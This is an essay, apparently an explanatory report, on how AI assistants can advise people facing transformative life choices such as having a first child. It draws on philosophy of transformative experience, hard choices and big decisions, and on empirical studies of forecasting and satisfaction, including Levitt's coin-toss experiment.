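# How AI assistants should advise people facing transformative life choices

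## What makes a choice transformative, and why that is a problem for an adviser

A transformative choice leads to an experience whose value the chooser cannot know beforehand and which may change what the chooser values. The standard example is having a first child, and others include emigrating, joining the army and entering a religious order. The idea in its current form comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul, author of *Transformative Experience* (2014). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* traces parts of it to earlier work by David Lewis on what only experience can teach, and by Edna Ullmann-Margalit on big decisions that change the person who makes them.

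Paul wrote mainly about people deciding for themselves, but anyone they ask for help faces the same difficulty. Increasingly, that adviser is an AI assistant. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, notes that many people consult ChatGPT about anything from what to cook to whether to leave a partner.

Suppose a 34-year-old whose partner would be content either way asks an assistant only, "Should I have a child?" This seems to be a request for a recommendation, which an assistant could easily write, but the basis for that recommendation would be a problem.

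### The four ingredients of a rational choice

On the standard account of rational choice, expected utility theory, a person needs justified beliefs about four things. Villiger lists them as the options, the outcomes each option can lead to, the probability of each outcome, and the value each outcome would have for the person. The rest is arithmetic. For each option, multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability and add up the products:

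expected value of an option = sum of (probability of outcome × value of outcome)

The rational choice is the option with the highest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a $100 bet on a football team that has a 50% chance of winning. A win brings $105 and a loss costs $100, so the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = $2.50, while not betting has an expected value of zero. Under a more cautious rule called maximin, the right choice is the option with the least bad worst outcome, which here is not betting. The two rules give different answers, but neither can be applied without the dollar amounts.

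Real people do not do such sums precisely, and *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) does not require them to. Its standard allows for rough values, overlooked outcomes and some mistaken beliefs, so its argument does not depend on prospective parents being bad at arithmetic.

Paul notes that when people in present-day Western culture deliberate about having children, they mostly try to imagine what parenthood would be like for them. Guides for prospective parents encourage this by asking where readers hope to be in five or ten years and whether a baby would make a happy life happier. The value people weigh is therefore largely the value of living through the result. Paul leaves aside moral reasons and impersonal ones, such as effects on the environment. She also grants that someone who wanted an heir, or more workers for a farm, would be choosing on a different basis.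 Her argument applies to people who want to decide by what the experience will be like, which probably covers most people who would ask an assistant.

### How the value goes missing

Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson to show that we cannot know some values in advance. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every scientific fact about colour but has never seen any. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson used the case to argue about whether physical facts are all the facts there are. Paul's argument requires only that Mary could not have known what seeing red is like before leaving the room.

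Mary does not know how red will look to her, so she does not know what feelings and desires the sight will cause. It might delight or terrify her. Even if someone guaranteed delight, she would not know what that delight would be like or how intense it would be. Paul concludes that Mary cannot know what value seeing red would have for her.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like in a way that only living through it can. She argues that having a first child does this for most people, because the physical and emotional intensity of pregnancy, birth and early care is new to them, as is their attachment to the child. Spending time with other people's children teaches a person how to hold a baby or change a nappy, but it does not produce the same hormonal changes or bond.

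The 34-year-old wants to decide by what parenthood would be like. According to the argument, they cannot know this until they are a parent, so they cannot know its value, and the fourth ingredient is missing. They would have no evidence for any number they put in its place, so the decision would not be rational even if the number turned out to be right. The argument does not favour staying childless either, because a person who declines on the grounds that they would hate parenthood is guessing at the same value.

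Paul considers several obvious ways out. One is to decide based on the features a person can know beforehand, such as the cost and the lost sleep. She answers that the unknown part may be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. Another is to use a decision rule made for ignorance, like maximin. But those rules deal with unknown probabilities, and they still need at least rough values for the outcomes. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can play safe by ordering the steak because they have eaten steak before, but someone who has never tasted Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, or anything like it has no such experience to go on. Listing "delicious" and "disgusting" as the two possible outcomes does not help much either, since the diner still does not know how delicious or how disgusting it might be.

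### Whose values count

The second half of the problem is personal transformation, a change in a person's core values or preferences brought about by an experience. Parenthood often causes such a change, while trying Vegemite rarely does. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) defines a transformative experience in the strict sense as one that both teaches people what the experience is like and transforms them personally. She thinks that discovering what the new life is like often leads people to care about different things.

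Her best-known illustration is a one-time offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted recommend it warmly, and explain that no human can understand what it is like. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) quotes a passage from the 2014 book in which a vampire bites a neighbour, then a vegetarian Buddhist, against her will. She too now loves being a vampire. The neighbour's recommendation is hard to interpret, since the bite itself may have produced it.

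The same doubt applies to a parent who says they would never go back. Suppose the 34-year-old now prizes free evenings and travel, but as a parent would prize evenings at home. Having a child may look like a loss by their present values and like the best thing they ever did by the values they would hold as a parent. In invented numbers, the childless life scores 7 and parenthood 4 by their present values, while the childless life scores 5 and parenthood 9 by the parent's values. If the parent's values get weight *w* and the present values get 1 − *w*, parenthood scores 4 + 5*w* overall and the childless life 7 − 2*w*. Parenthood comes out ahead when *w* is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

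The answer depends on *w*, and no fact about children or about the 34-year-old determines it. Standard decision theory works from a person's present preferences, which amounts to setting *w* at zero, and it contains no argument for doing so when the person expects those preferences to change. The calculation above is a crude version of the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves in a weighted sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that this proposal has people treat their future selves like strangers whose interests they must balance against their own. She also objects that it assumes a common scale for the two sets of scores. The invented numbers also assume that scale, which may not exist.

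Saving for retirement also trades what a person wants now against what they will want later. It raises a milder form of the question because a saver has a fair idea of what a retired person will want.

### What evidence about other people can supply

The main reply to Paul, made by Dougherty and colleagues, is that people can reasonably estimate how good or bad an experience would be without knowing what it is like. Few people know what torture is like, and nobody needs to try it before rationally declining. Dougherty and colleagues give the example of a fairground closet offering an experience that almost no one has had before. Thousands of visitors have gone in and every one of them valued it greatly, so their testimony alone gives a newcomer excellent evidence that the closet is worth entering. They add that people can also learn from watching how others behave and from comparing the new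 experience with similar ones. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves the work has some grounds for expecting to like being a parent. *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* (Sharadin, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion using "linking principles", which are statistical regularities that connect a person's traits and an experience's features to whether that person is likely to find it good or bad. For example, people with unusually sensitive taste buds tend to dislike strong flavours, so one of them can predict a bad encounter with Vegemite. Sharadin also uses Paul's point about swamping against her. If the unknown part of parenthood outweighs everything else, a prospective parent only needs to know whether that part is good or bad, not its exact value. He thinks this is why people seek advice from those who resemble them.

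According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul responds that people who rely on others' verdicts are no longer choosing by what the experience will be like. They are also not choosing authentically, on this view, because authenticity requires people to assign the value themselves. Paul's argument seems the weaker one. Dougherty and colleagues point out that people can aim to satisfy their own preferences while learning from others what would satisfy them, and it is hard to see what is inauthentic about that.

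But the closet is an easy case because its visitors all agree, whereas parents disagree. Dougherty and colleagues accept that evidence about life-changing choices is often thin or messy, and that shifting preferences pose a real problem for decision theory. They deny only that these problems come from the novelty of the experience, and think they arise throughout the theory of choice. That point is important for philosophers but helps an adviser less, because an adviser has to deal with messy evidence and shifting preferences wherever they come from.

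### Why the problem passes to an adviser

The 34-year-old has never been a parent, but many other people have, and an assistant can draw on what many of them have written to help fill that gap. In the *Précis*, Paul encourages people to gather what they can from science, doctors, friends and relatives. But she says that people can learn from these sources only what parenthood was like for others, not what it will be like for them.

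In her earlier paper, Paul allows that the ordinary calculation could go ahead if a perfect physical duplicate of the 34-year-old had a child and reported back on how to value having one. This is a useful measure of how much an adviser would need to know. Every real adviser falls short of it, though a sister with two children may come fairly close. An assistant is further from it, because it has facts about millions of people but only one short message from the person it is advising.

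It could ask for more, and Villiger considers how much that would help. Suppose a system with access to the 34-year-old's diary, messages and viewing history finds that they watch a lot of baby videos. To predict anything from this, the system needs a generalisation, for example that people who watch many such videos tend to value parenthood, and that comes from other people. The personal data have only put the 34-year-old into a narrower reference class, which is the group of people whose results are used to predict one person's result. The system could instead generalise from the person's own past, perhaps having noticed that the more warmly they write about an option, the more they enjoy it afterwards. That rule is about them, but it comes from choices of job, flat or holiday, and nothing shows that it holds for a first child. In Villiger's account, then, a prediction about parenthood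 cannot draw on this person's own values.

Villiger concludes that AI does not make rational choice possible in these cases. That may be too strict, since anyone persuaded by Dougherty and colleagues will reply that a reasonable estimate requires only evidence from a well-matched group, and that we expect no more of a weather forecast. Villiger's other point is stronger. Even if the assistant could accurately predict how much the 34-year-old would value parenthood and how their values would shift, it would still have to decide how much weight the future values deserve, which is a normative question that more data will not answer.

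Human advisers face this problem too. In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) asks when it is permissible to try to stop someone else from making a transformative choice. In a University of Cambridge article, he observes that outsiders cannot know the future person's interests until after the choice, and that it is unclear whether the present or the future person's interests should count.

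An adviser also cannot rely on the usual test of good advice, which is to ask the person later whether they are glad they took it. A parent may say yes because of values that parenthood gave them, and someone who stayed childless cannot compare their life with one they never lived.

### Five stances and three risks

An assistant can still respond to the 34-year-old in several ways. Five general approaches, or stances, cover most of what it might do:

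- Giving outcome data: the assistant reports statistics on how people who made the choice fared afterwards, for parents in general or for a reference class that resembles the person asking.
- Relaying lived testimony: the assistant passes on first-person accounts from people who have had the experience in question, here parents, and perhaps also people who have lived the alternative.
- Framing the choice as revelation, which is Paul's own answer: the assistant asks whether the person wants to find out what parenthood is like and who they would become through it, and treats that discovery as a reason for choosing.
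- Declining to estimate the informed choice: an informed choice is what a person would choose if they had all the relevant knowledge, including knowledge of what each option is like. The assistant tells the 34-year-old that it cannot work out what theirs would be, and does not guess.
- Helping the person reason: the assistant asks questions, sets out considerations and points to gaps or conflicts in the person's thinking, while the person does the weighing.

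These can be combined in one conversation, and each carries three risks. The first is influence, where the assistant shifts a person's choice or values in ways the person has not noticed or would not endorse. It might do this just by describing one life more vividly than the other. The second is paternalism, where the assistant withholds or filters information, or steers the person, against their wishes and for their supposed good. Leaving out discouraging findings that the 34-year-old asked to see would be an example. The third is false confidence, where advice appears to settle a question that the evidence leaves open, such as a plain "yes, you would be happy as a parent" or an equally plain "no".

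## Recognising a transformative choice and learning what the person needs

Before adopting any of these stances, an assistant needs to know what kind of choice the person faces and what help they want. It cannot tell either from the question "Should I have a child?", which also leaves out basic facts such as the person's age and whether they have a partner.

### Easy, hard and transformative choices

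Villiger sorts choices into three kinds. In an easy choice, the person's values and the available facts are enough to rank the options. Oxford University Press' *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021) gives the example of planning the week's groceries, which depends on fairly stable tastes, prices and the time available to shop. Easy choices can still take a lot of work, such as comparing six mortgages to find the lowest total cost. An assistant can do the sums and tell the borrower which one to take.

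In a hard choice, the person may understand both options well and still be unable to rank them. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) describes a diner who tries lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds that neither tastes better. To check whether they are equally good, the diner adds whipped cream to the pie, which definitely improves it. If the two desserts had been equal, the improved pie would now taste better than the sorbet. But the diner may well find that neither is better even now, in which case the original desserts were not equal either. Chang says that they are on a par, meaning that they really do differ in value but the difference favours neither. Villiger's example is a choice between becoming a physician, which stands for helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which stands for pursuing truth.

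An assistant can run the same check in conversation. If someone says that two job offers are about equal, it can ask whether an extra $1,000 a year from one of them would settle the matter. If it would, the offers were close to equal and the person could have tossed a coin. If it wouldn't, the offers may be on a par, but someone who knows too little about the jobs would give the same answer. Chang replies that ignorance cannot explain the dessert case, because diners are the authorities on what tastes good to them. However, she extends this to careers partly by extrapolation, and nobody has that kind of authority over a career they have not started. So the assistant also needs to ask what the person could find out that would settle the choice. Someone who lacks facts will often name one, such as the working hours, while someone whose options are on a par may say that nothing would. Someone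 facing a transformative choice will probably say they need to know what the new life is like, or who they would become in it.

An assistant that mistakes a hard choice for an easy one will declare one option better or say that the choice makes no difference, and the person may never realise that they could settle the matter by committing to one option. The mistake is tempting because rational choice theory treats no choice as difficult in principle, only as difficult to calculate, as Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues in *Difficult Choices*. An assistant also cannot detect parity from behaviour because, as Villiger points out, someone who commits to tennis over soccer will choose tennis again next time, just as if they had always preferred it. Chang (2015) describes in *Featured Philosopher* how she made a related mistake. She could not tell whether law or philosophy was better, so she took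 the safer option and became a lawyer. It did not suit her, and she now thinks she was wrong to assume that one option had to be better.

An assistant that treats a transformative choice as easy creates false confidence. If it treats the choice as merely hard, it may tell the person to commit when they cannot yet put a value on one of the options. It can also make the opposite error and treat an easy choice as transformative, for example by asking someone who wants to compare mortgages who they hope to become.

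Philosophers disagree about whether becoming a parent is a hard choice or a transformative one. Chang lists whether to have a family among the standard hard choices. In *Transformative Choices* (2015), she argues, like Dougherty and colleagues, that people can put a rough value on parenthood beforehand. She adds that some of what is good and bad about being a parent does not depend on how it feels. She also notes that a person can at least know that having a child is better than being skinned alive. But the 34-year-old is comparing parenthood with a decent childless life, and the rough values of the two could easily overlap. Chang allows that a person might then treat the options as on a par. An assistant does not have to settle this dispute, because the same choice can be hard in some respects and transformative in others.

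### The marks of a big decision

The topic of a decision is a poor guide to whether it is transformative. *An investigation of big life decisions* (Camilleri, 2023) sorts these decisions into 58 types, but two people making the same type of decision can be in very different positions. *Opting* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1984–85; later reworked as *Big Decisions*, 2006) gives the example of changing religion. Gustav Mahler, who was Jewish, became a Christian to remove an obstacle to his career, which may have been a fairly ordinary decision, unlike St Paul's conversion.

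Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" for making a big decision knowingly, and describes four features of it. The options are likely to change the person's core beliefs and desires. The decision is impossible or prohibitively difficult to reverse. The person is aware of having a genuine choice and of how important it is. Afterwards, they still think about the option they rejected and may judge how their life has gone by comparing it with that option.

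She distinguishes opting from converting and drifting, which can look the same from outside. People who are converting know that their life is about to change but feel that they have no choice, and they come to see their old life as wrong. People who are drifting know that they are making decisions but do not notice that any of them is big. They move in small steps and realise only in retrospect that those steps decided the shape of their life. Some people end up in a career or a marriage this way.

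An assistant can turn her account into questions:

- Do you expect this to change what you care about, and what do you think now of the person you might become?
- If it went badly, what could you undo, and at what cost?
- Do you feel that you have a real choice? If not, does the pressure come from your own conviction or from someone else?
- What will happen if you make no decision for the next two years?
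- Which option would you keep wondering about if you turned it down?

The first question comes from a story in a note to *Big Decisions*. A man hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as his friends had after having theirs. He eventually had a child and became just as boring, but he was happy. Ullmann-Margalit asks who can judge whether he chose rightly. Chang answers that people can take a likely change into account in their present preferences. Someone who dreads parenthood but learns that they might come to love it may now want to take the risk. Someone else may regard that later happiness as self-deception and become more reluctant. An assistant can ask the 34-year-old which reaction they have, since it cannot guess.

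The question about the next two years tests for drifting. A 34-year-old who keeps putting off the decision may believe they are keeping both options open, when waiting could eventually rule one out. The question about having a real choice matters more for someone who feels called to a religious order. They may not want to compare alternatives, and an assistant that insists on a comparison has misunderstood them. Still, Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people sometimes escape a difficult decision by making one option seem inevitable, so the assistant can fairly ask once whether they have considered anything else.

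Her practical suggestion is to break a big step into smaller, reversible ones. Someone offered a professorship abroad could teach there for a term, then bring the family for a year, and only then decide. This resembles drifting, and an assistant that recommends it should identify the first step the person could not reverse. The method works less well for deciding whether to have a child, because no trial comes close to actually having one.

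The answers will rarely give a plain yes or no. *The transformative potential of decisions*, by Hechtlinger, Leuker and Hertwig, treats transformative potential as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how long people expect the effects to last. *How people make life's biggest decisions* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2025) describes later work that analysed personal narratives, books, online forums and news articles and identified five dimensions: conflicting considerations, change of self, uncertainty about what the experience will be like, irreversibility and risk. Decisions differ in which of these matter most, and the researchers propose a different strategy for each. For example, arranging housing before emigrating reduces the risk but doesn't help someone whose main worry is that they will no longer feel at home in either country.

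### Dividing the request

Much of what the 34-year-old needs to know is quite ordinary, and an assistant can separate it from the part that only experience reveals.

| Part of the request | What the assistant can find out or explain | What it needs to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Costs of childcare and housing, and likely loss of income | Country, earnings, savings, and who would work less |
| Law | Parental leave, job protection, and rules on adoption and fertility treatment | Country, type of employment, and whether there is a partner |
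| Fertility by age | How the chance of conceiving changes over the coming years, and how much a test can reveal | Who would carry the pregnancy, their age, and any known medical problems |
| Reversibility | That nobody can undo having a child, while a decision to wait stays open for a time | Whether adoption or treatment would be acceptable later |
| Deadlines | Which dates are fixed, such as a clinic's age limit | Why the question has come up now |
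| The experience itself | Only how it has gone for other people | What the person hopes for and fears |

An assistant may be able to inform someone about only part of a topic. It can report how much sleep new parents tend to lose, but not what it would be like for this person to be that tired while looking after their own baby.

Sometimes the facts decide the matter, as when a couple finds that they have less time than they thought or cannot afford a child for another three years. Otherwise the assistant should not present a long list of facts as if it settled the choice, since the last row of the table may outweigh all the others. How much that row matters depends on the person. Chang argues that choosing to have a child is mainly about whether to bring someone into one's life and into the world, and only partly about what one will experience. Anyone who sees it that way can know more of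 what matters to them in advance.

In other cases, people can find out nearly everything they need to know. A 58-year-old reader commented under the Oxford University Press article that he had worked in manufacturing for most of his adult life and dreamed of becoming a financial planner. He had a wife to support and asked how to decide whether the change was foolish. It might well transform him, but he could probably answer most of his question by finding out the training costs, the starting pay and how long his savings would last.

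### When the label does harm

The Max Planck Institute counts reporting a sexual assault and fleeing a war among transformative decisions. Both can change a life in unpredictable ways, but a person in danger needs safety before help with uncertainty about their future values.

Suppose someone asks whether to leave a partner who hits them. They may never have lived alone, and leaving may change them a great deal, but the violence is plainly bad, just as torture is. The assistant shouldn't dwell on how leaving might change them, because that would treat violence and safety as two lives that nobody can evaluate in advance. It should say clearly that the violence is dangerous, ask whether the person is safe now, and direct them to people who can help them plan how to leave safely.

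If a partner is hiding the 34-year-old's contraception, or threatening to throw them out unless they agree to have a child, the 34-year-old does not have the genuine choice that opting requires. The assistant should deal with this coercion first. It should not call it coercion when parents keep hinting that they would like grandchildren.

In an acute crisis, even good questions can be the wrong response. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) classes open-ended questions that help people explore their feelings as safe behaviour, but it classes any attempt to advise on a medical emergency or mental health crisis, instead of referring the person to a human expert, as overreach. Someone who writes that they cannot go on and must leave their family tonight needs another person's help immediately, and the decision about the family can nearly always wait.

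The label is also wrong for a practical question. A person who asks how much parental leave they would get may have decided long ago whether to have children. An assistant that responds by exploring whether they really want to be a parent puts its own idea of what they should be thinking about ahead of what they asked, which is mildly paternalistic and irritating.

### How much to ask

Asking all these questions would turn a one-line message into a long interview, but evidence suggests that answering without context is risky. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. Another AI model then rated how safe each answer was, first for a generic user and then for users with detailed profiles. For highly vulnerable users, those with several problems at once, such as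 debt, illness and isolation, the same answers' ratings fell from about 5 to about 3 on a seven-point scale. Ratings for users with few vulnerabilities stayed the same or rose. An older test, *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), found that 18 models averaged only 18.6% on safety judged for the particular user.

A study by Kempermann and colleagues gives a reason not to rely on people to mention what matters. The researchers added one, three or five personal facts to each question. In one version they added the facts that users said they would be most likely to disclose, and in another the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice. Neither version fully closed the gap. These results are preliminary, because the researchers did not systematically check the AI ratings against human ones. The study also does not show that asking for more information would solve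 the problem, because the models could not ask questions.

Questions have drawbacks too. They take time, may pry into things the person would rather keep private, and can influence the person, since being asked about regret makes regret seem more important. Villiger describes a stopping rule for people comparing options: stop searching once the drawbacks of continuing outweigh the expected gain. By the same rule, an assistant should ask a question only if different answers would lead to noticeably different advice.

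For the 34-year-old, two opening questions probably pass that test. The first is why they are thinking about this now, since the answer could reveal a deadline, pressure from a partner or a crisis. The second is whether they want facts, other people's experiences, help thinking it through or a direct opinion. The assistant can ask both while offering something useful, such as an outline of which parts of the decision depend on age. If the person would rather not answer, it can still reply in general terms, provided it states its assumptions about their age, country and freedom to choose.

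## Giving data on how others fared

If the 34-year-old replies that they want facts, the assistant can give outcome data as well as information about costs and the law. The best argument for including outcome data is that the person will otherwise rely on their own forecast of how they would feel, and such forecasts tend to be wrong in predictable ways.

### How well people forecast their own satisfaction

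*(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) compared people's forecasts of their life satisfaction with how satisfied they later were. It used a large German survey in which, every year from 1991 to 2004, people rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and predicted what it would be in five years. The study took the prediction each person made in the first interview after a major event, such as losing a spouse or getting married, and compared it with their rating five years later, allowing for their age and usual level of satisfaction. The questions were about life in general, which is an advantage because asking people how a particular event will affect them can lead them to exaggerate its importance.

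In the first year after losing a spouse, people's satisfaction was 1.24 points below its earlier level. After three years the gap had almost disappeared. But newly widowed people had not expected to recover so fully, and their five-year forecasts were too low by 0.63 points on average. Odermatt and Stutzer measure this kind of error with a ratio:

bias = (predicted effect − actual effect after five years) ÷ (effect now − actual effect after five years)

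A bias of 0 means people foresee the whole adjustment, and a bias of 1 means they expect to go on feeling as they do now. If we treat the effect of widowhood after five years as zero, the bias is about 0.63 ÷ 1.24, or roughly 0.5, so widowed people foresaw only about half of their recovery.

People who had lost a job or become disabled were also too pessimistic, while newly married people were too optimistic. People who had separated or divorced made no consistent error. Unexpected events, such as finding a new partner, could explain some of the mistakes. But those who stayed widowed or disabled made errors of a similar size, so part of the explanation is probably that people get used to their new circumstances.

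All these people made their forecasts after the event, so they already knew more about what it was like than someone who is still deciding. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that the researchers think people might choose differently if they knew how quickly they would adapt. They add that people adapt more easily to material goods than to social circumstances. An assistant could mention this to someone considering a better-paid job abroad, since they may get used to the bigger flat long before they get used to living far from their friends. Odermatt and Stutzer also describe earlier research which found that, after the Berlin Wall fell, East Germans were too optimistic about their future satisfaction, especially those who moved to the west.

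This is a good reason to offer people some outside evidence, but it does not show that the evidence helps, because nobody in the German study saw any statistics before making a forecast. Odermatt and Stutzer also did not study the birth of a child.

### Who the figures describe

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to have children, and many people decide whether to have them based on whether they expect to like it. Because of this selection, a difference in satisfaction between parents and childless people partly reflects how the two groups already differed. The childless group includes people who never wanted a child and people who badly wanted one and could not have one.

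Selection can matter a lot to someone who is undecided. In an invented example, 1,000 people chose some option, of whom 900 were eager beforehand and 100 were undecided.

| Before choosing | People | Satisfied afterwards | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 900 | 765 | 85% |
| Undecided | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

An assistant that reports the 80% figure to an undecided user misleads them, even though the figure is correct. The people most like them had a rate of 35%, but they make up so little of the sample that they hardly affect the overall rate. The assistant can avoid this mistake only if it knows that the user is undecided and has separate figures for the two groups, which published averages often don't provide.

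The 35% is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 people. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere between about 26% and 44%. Matching the user more closely usually leaves less data. If the assistant narrows the group further by asking questions or reading the user's messages and diary, it may end up with a dozen people who resemble the user closely, and a margin of error of about 27 points either way.

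A rate of 35% also does not show that the user should decline. That depends on how undecided people who declined fared, and the table does not include them. If only 30% of them were satisfied with their decision, accepting looks slightly better. Undecided people may tend to be less satisfied whatever they do.

### An experiment with undecided people

The ideal way to find out how a choice affects undecided people is to let chance decide for a large number of them. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) came close to this. The economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. For most questions, heads meant making a change and tails meant leaving things as they were. Levitt asked people to follow the result for at least two months, and surveyed them after two and six months. The study collected 22,511 usable tosses, on questions ranging from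 dyeing their hair to leaving their partner.

Levitt explains why undecided people are the right ones to study by imagining an experiment that forces 500 of 1,000 married couples to divorce. The result would be an average for all married couples, many of them happy, so it would be of little use to a couple on the verge of separating.

Many people ignored the coin, especially on important questions. After six months, those who got heads on an important question were 11.2 percentage points more likely to have made the change than those who got tails. Comparing everyone who changed with everyone who did not would bring selection back in, so Levitt compared the two coin results instead:

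effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

The coin was random, so the heads and tails groups started out alike on average. If the coin affected happiness only by affecting what people did, any difference in happiness between the groups must come from the roughly one person in nine whose action depended on it. Dividing the difference by that share gives the effect on those people. For important questions at six months, Levitt estimated a gain of 2.15 points on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.4. This corresponds to a difference of only about 0.24 points between the two groups, since 0.24 ÷ 0.112 is about 2.15.

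The effect is large, and it is surprising because people who are truly torn between two options should do about equally well on average with either. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes. In the press release *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), he turned this into a rule of thumb that people who can't decide should choose the change.

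An assistant should not pass that rule on to the 34-year-old. Levitt's clearest results for important decisions came from people who were thinking of quitting a job or ending a relationship. The estimated gains at six months were 5.2 points for quitting and 2.7 for ending a relationship. Even these estimates are imprecise, and the interval for quitting a job runs from about 0.7 to 9.7 points, nearly the whole scale. Only 415 of the tosses were about having a child. The estimate for them at six months was a loss of 0.45 points, with an interval from a loss of about 3 to a gain of about 2, which is compatible with parenthood making people much worse off, much better off or anything in between.

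The timing is an even bigger problem. Someone who conceived after the coin toss would not normally have given birth six months later. Most of those who reported making the change had probably decided to have a child or were expecting one, so their answers are very weak evidence about being a parent.

The participants were also unusual. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, many were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and all were willing to toss a coin over a decision in their lives. Levitt received only 8,159 completed surveys at six months, partly because the study ended before some people were due to be surveyed. He used reports from participants' friends to check whether the missing answers distorted his results. Happy people who had made a change seemed more likely to reply, which he thinks inflated the raw difference in happiness between people who made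 a change and those who didn't by 10–20%. He found no strong sign that this affected the estimates based on the coin toss.

The study still shows why it is risky to simply compare people who made a change with those who did not. At six months, people who reported having a child were about 0.4 points happier than those who did not, while the estimate based on the coin toss was negative. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, but an assistant that had seen only the first might have called it mildly encouraging.

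### What an average leaves out

Suppose a much larger experiment found that having a child raises an undecided person's happiness by 0.2 points on average. That could mean everyone gains 0.2 points, in which case the decision hardly matters for happiness. But the average would be the same if 60% of people gained 2 points and 40% lost 2.5, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.2. The decision would then matter a great deal for happiness, and nobody's change would be close to the average.

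More data would not fully solve this. In *Transformative Treatments*, Paul and Healy (2018) discuss what statisticians call the fundamental identification problem: nobody can observe the same person both with and without a child. Researchers therefore compare groups to estimate average effects. They can sometimes show that the effect differs between, say, younger and older parents, but they can never measure it for one person. For the 34-year-old, the spread of outcomes among parents would be more useful than the average alone, because it would at least show how badly things can go and how often.

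An average also depends on when researchers measure it. In the German study, widowhood appeared to lower satisfaction severely in the first year but had almost no effect after three years. Levitt's participants answered after six months, and he could not follow them for longer because publishing the results had revealed the experiment's purpose. A figure from a baby's first year need not hold when the child is ten, so an assistant that quotes one should mention the child's age. Later figures should not automatically replace early ones, because a hard first year still matters, and a person with little money or support may have good reason to give it extra weight.

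### When the choice changes the person who answers

Odermatt and Stutzer treat adaptation as a change in people's preferences. This raises again the problem of the parent who is glad because of values that parenthood gave them. Paul and Healy argue that even a perfect experiment would not remove this problem.

One version of Paul's vampire story is a randomised trial. Psychologists divide a group of students at random, and a vampire bites everyone in one half. Only a minority of the students wanted to be vampires beforehand. Afterwards, all the bitten students are delighted and none wants to go back, while the other half feel as they did before. Because the groups were chosen at random, selection cannot explain the difference, so the bite must have caused the satisfaction. But this does not show that the students had always wanted to be vampires without realising it, because the bite replaced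 their human preferences with a vampire's.

Paul and Healy's more realistic case is an introductory economics course that makes students more selfish. The course may have given them new values, or it may have helped them act on values they already had. The data would fit both explanations even if researchers sorted the students by how selfish they were at the start and randomised within each group. Asking the students would not settle it either, because someone whose values the course has replaced may sincerely say that it opened their eyes.

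Paul and Healy say that having a child may replace people's core preferences. When an experience does this, they add, researchers can no longer use the comparison group to tell what people who had the experience would have been like without it, because the two groups end up differing in what they care about as well as in what has happened to them.

In the invented scores from the start of the report, the childless life gets 7 and parenthood 4 on the 34-year-old's present values, while the childless life gets 5 and parenthood 9 on a parent's values. In a survey, parents would rate parenthood and childless people would rate being childless, so the scores would be 9 and 7, and parenthood would appear to bring a gain of 2 points. But parenthood is a loss of 3 points on the person's present values and a gain of 4 on a parent's values, so the survey result would match neither, even if everyone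 answered honestly.

The data is still useful. Paul and Healy present their argument as a challenge to researchers to find better methods, and they accept that an experience can cause people to report more satisfaction. Someone who wants to be satisfied later, and doesn't mind whether their values change, can still learn something from the parents' ratings. For someone who would see that change as a loss, they are much weaker evidence for having a child. The assistant can explain this in a sentence when it gives the figures.

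An assistant can also look for data on outcomes that mean the same thing even if the choice changes what the person values, such as hours of sleep lost or a fall in income. How much the person minds these losses may change, but they will know what the researchers measured.

### Why someone else's score is hard to convert

Another difficulty arises when someone fills the gap in the expected value calculation with what parenthood was worth to others. Villiger, drawing on a 2020 paper by the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, argues that this does not work without shared anchor points.

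The numbers in expected utility theory are like temperatures in that their zero point and unit size are set by convention. A temperature of 70 means nothing to someone who does not know which scale it is on. People can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because they know two fixed points on both scales, the freezing and boiling points of water.

Suppose the 34-year-old's sister scores losing her job at 10, an ordinary year at 50 and parenthood at 70. The 34-year-old scores losing a job at 0 and an ordinary year at 20. If both of those outcomes are exactly as good or bad for one sibling as for the other, they can serve as anchors. A gap of 40 on the sister's scale then equals a gap of 20 on the 34-year-old's, and the conversion is:

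34-year-old's score = 0.5 × sister's score − 5

Her 70 for parenthood becomes a 30. With only one anchor, the ordinary year, the 34-year-old would know that parenthood scores above 20, but not whether that means 21 or 200. Even the two anchors are doubtful, since losing a job may be much worse for one sibling than for the other. Villiger thinks suitable anchors do not seem to exist.

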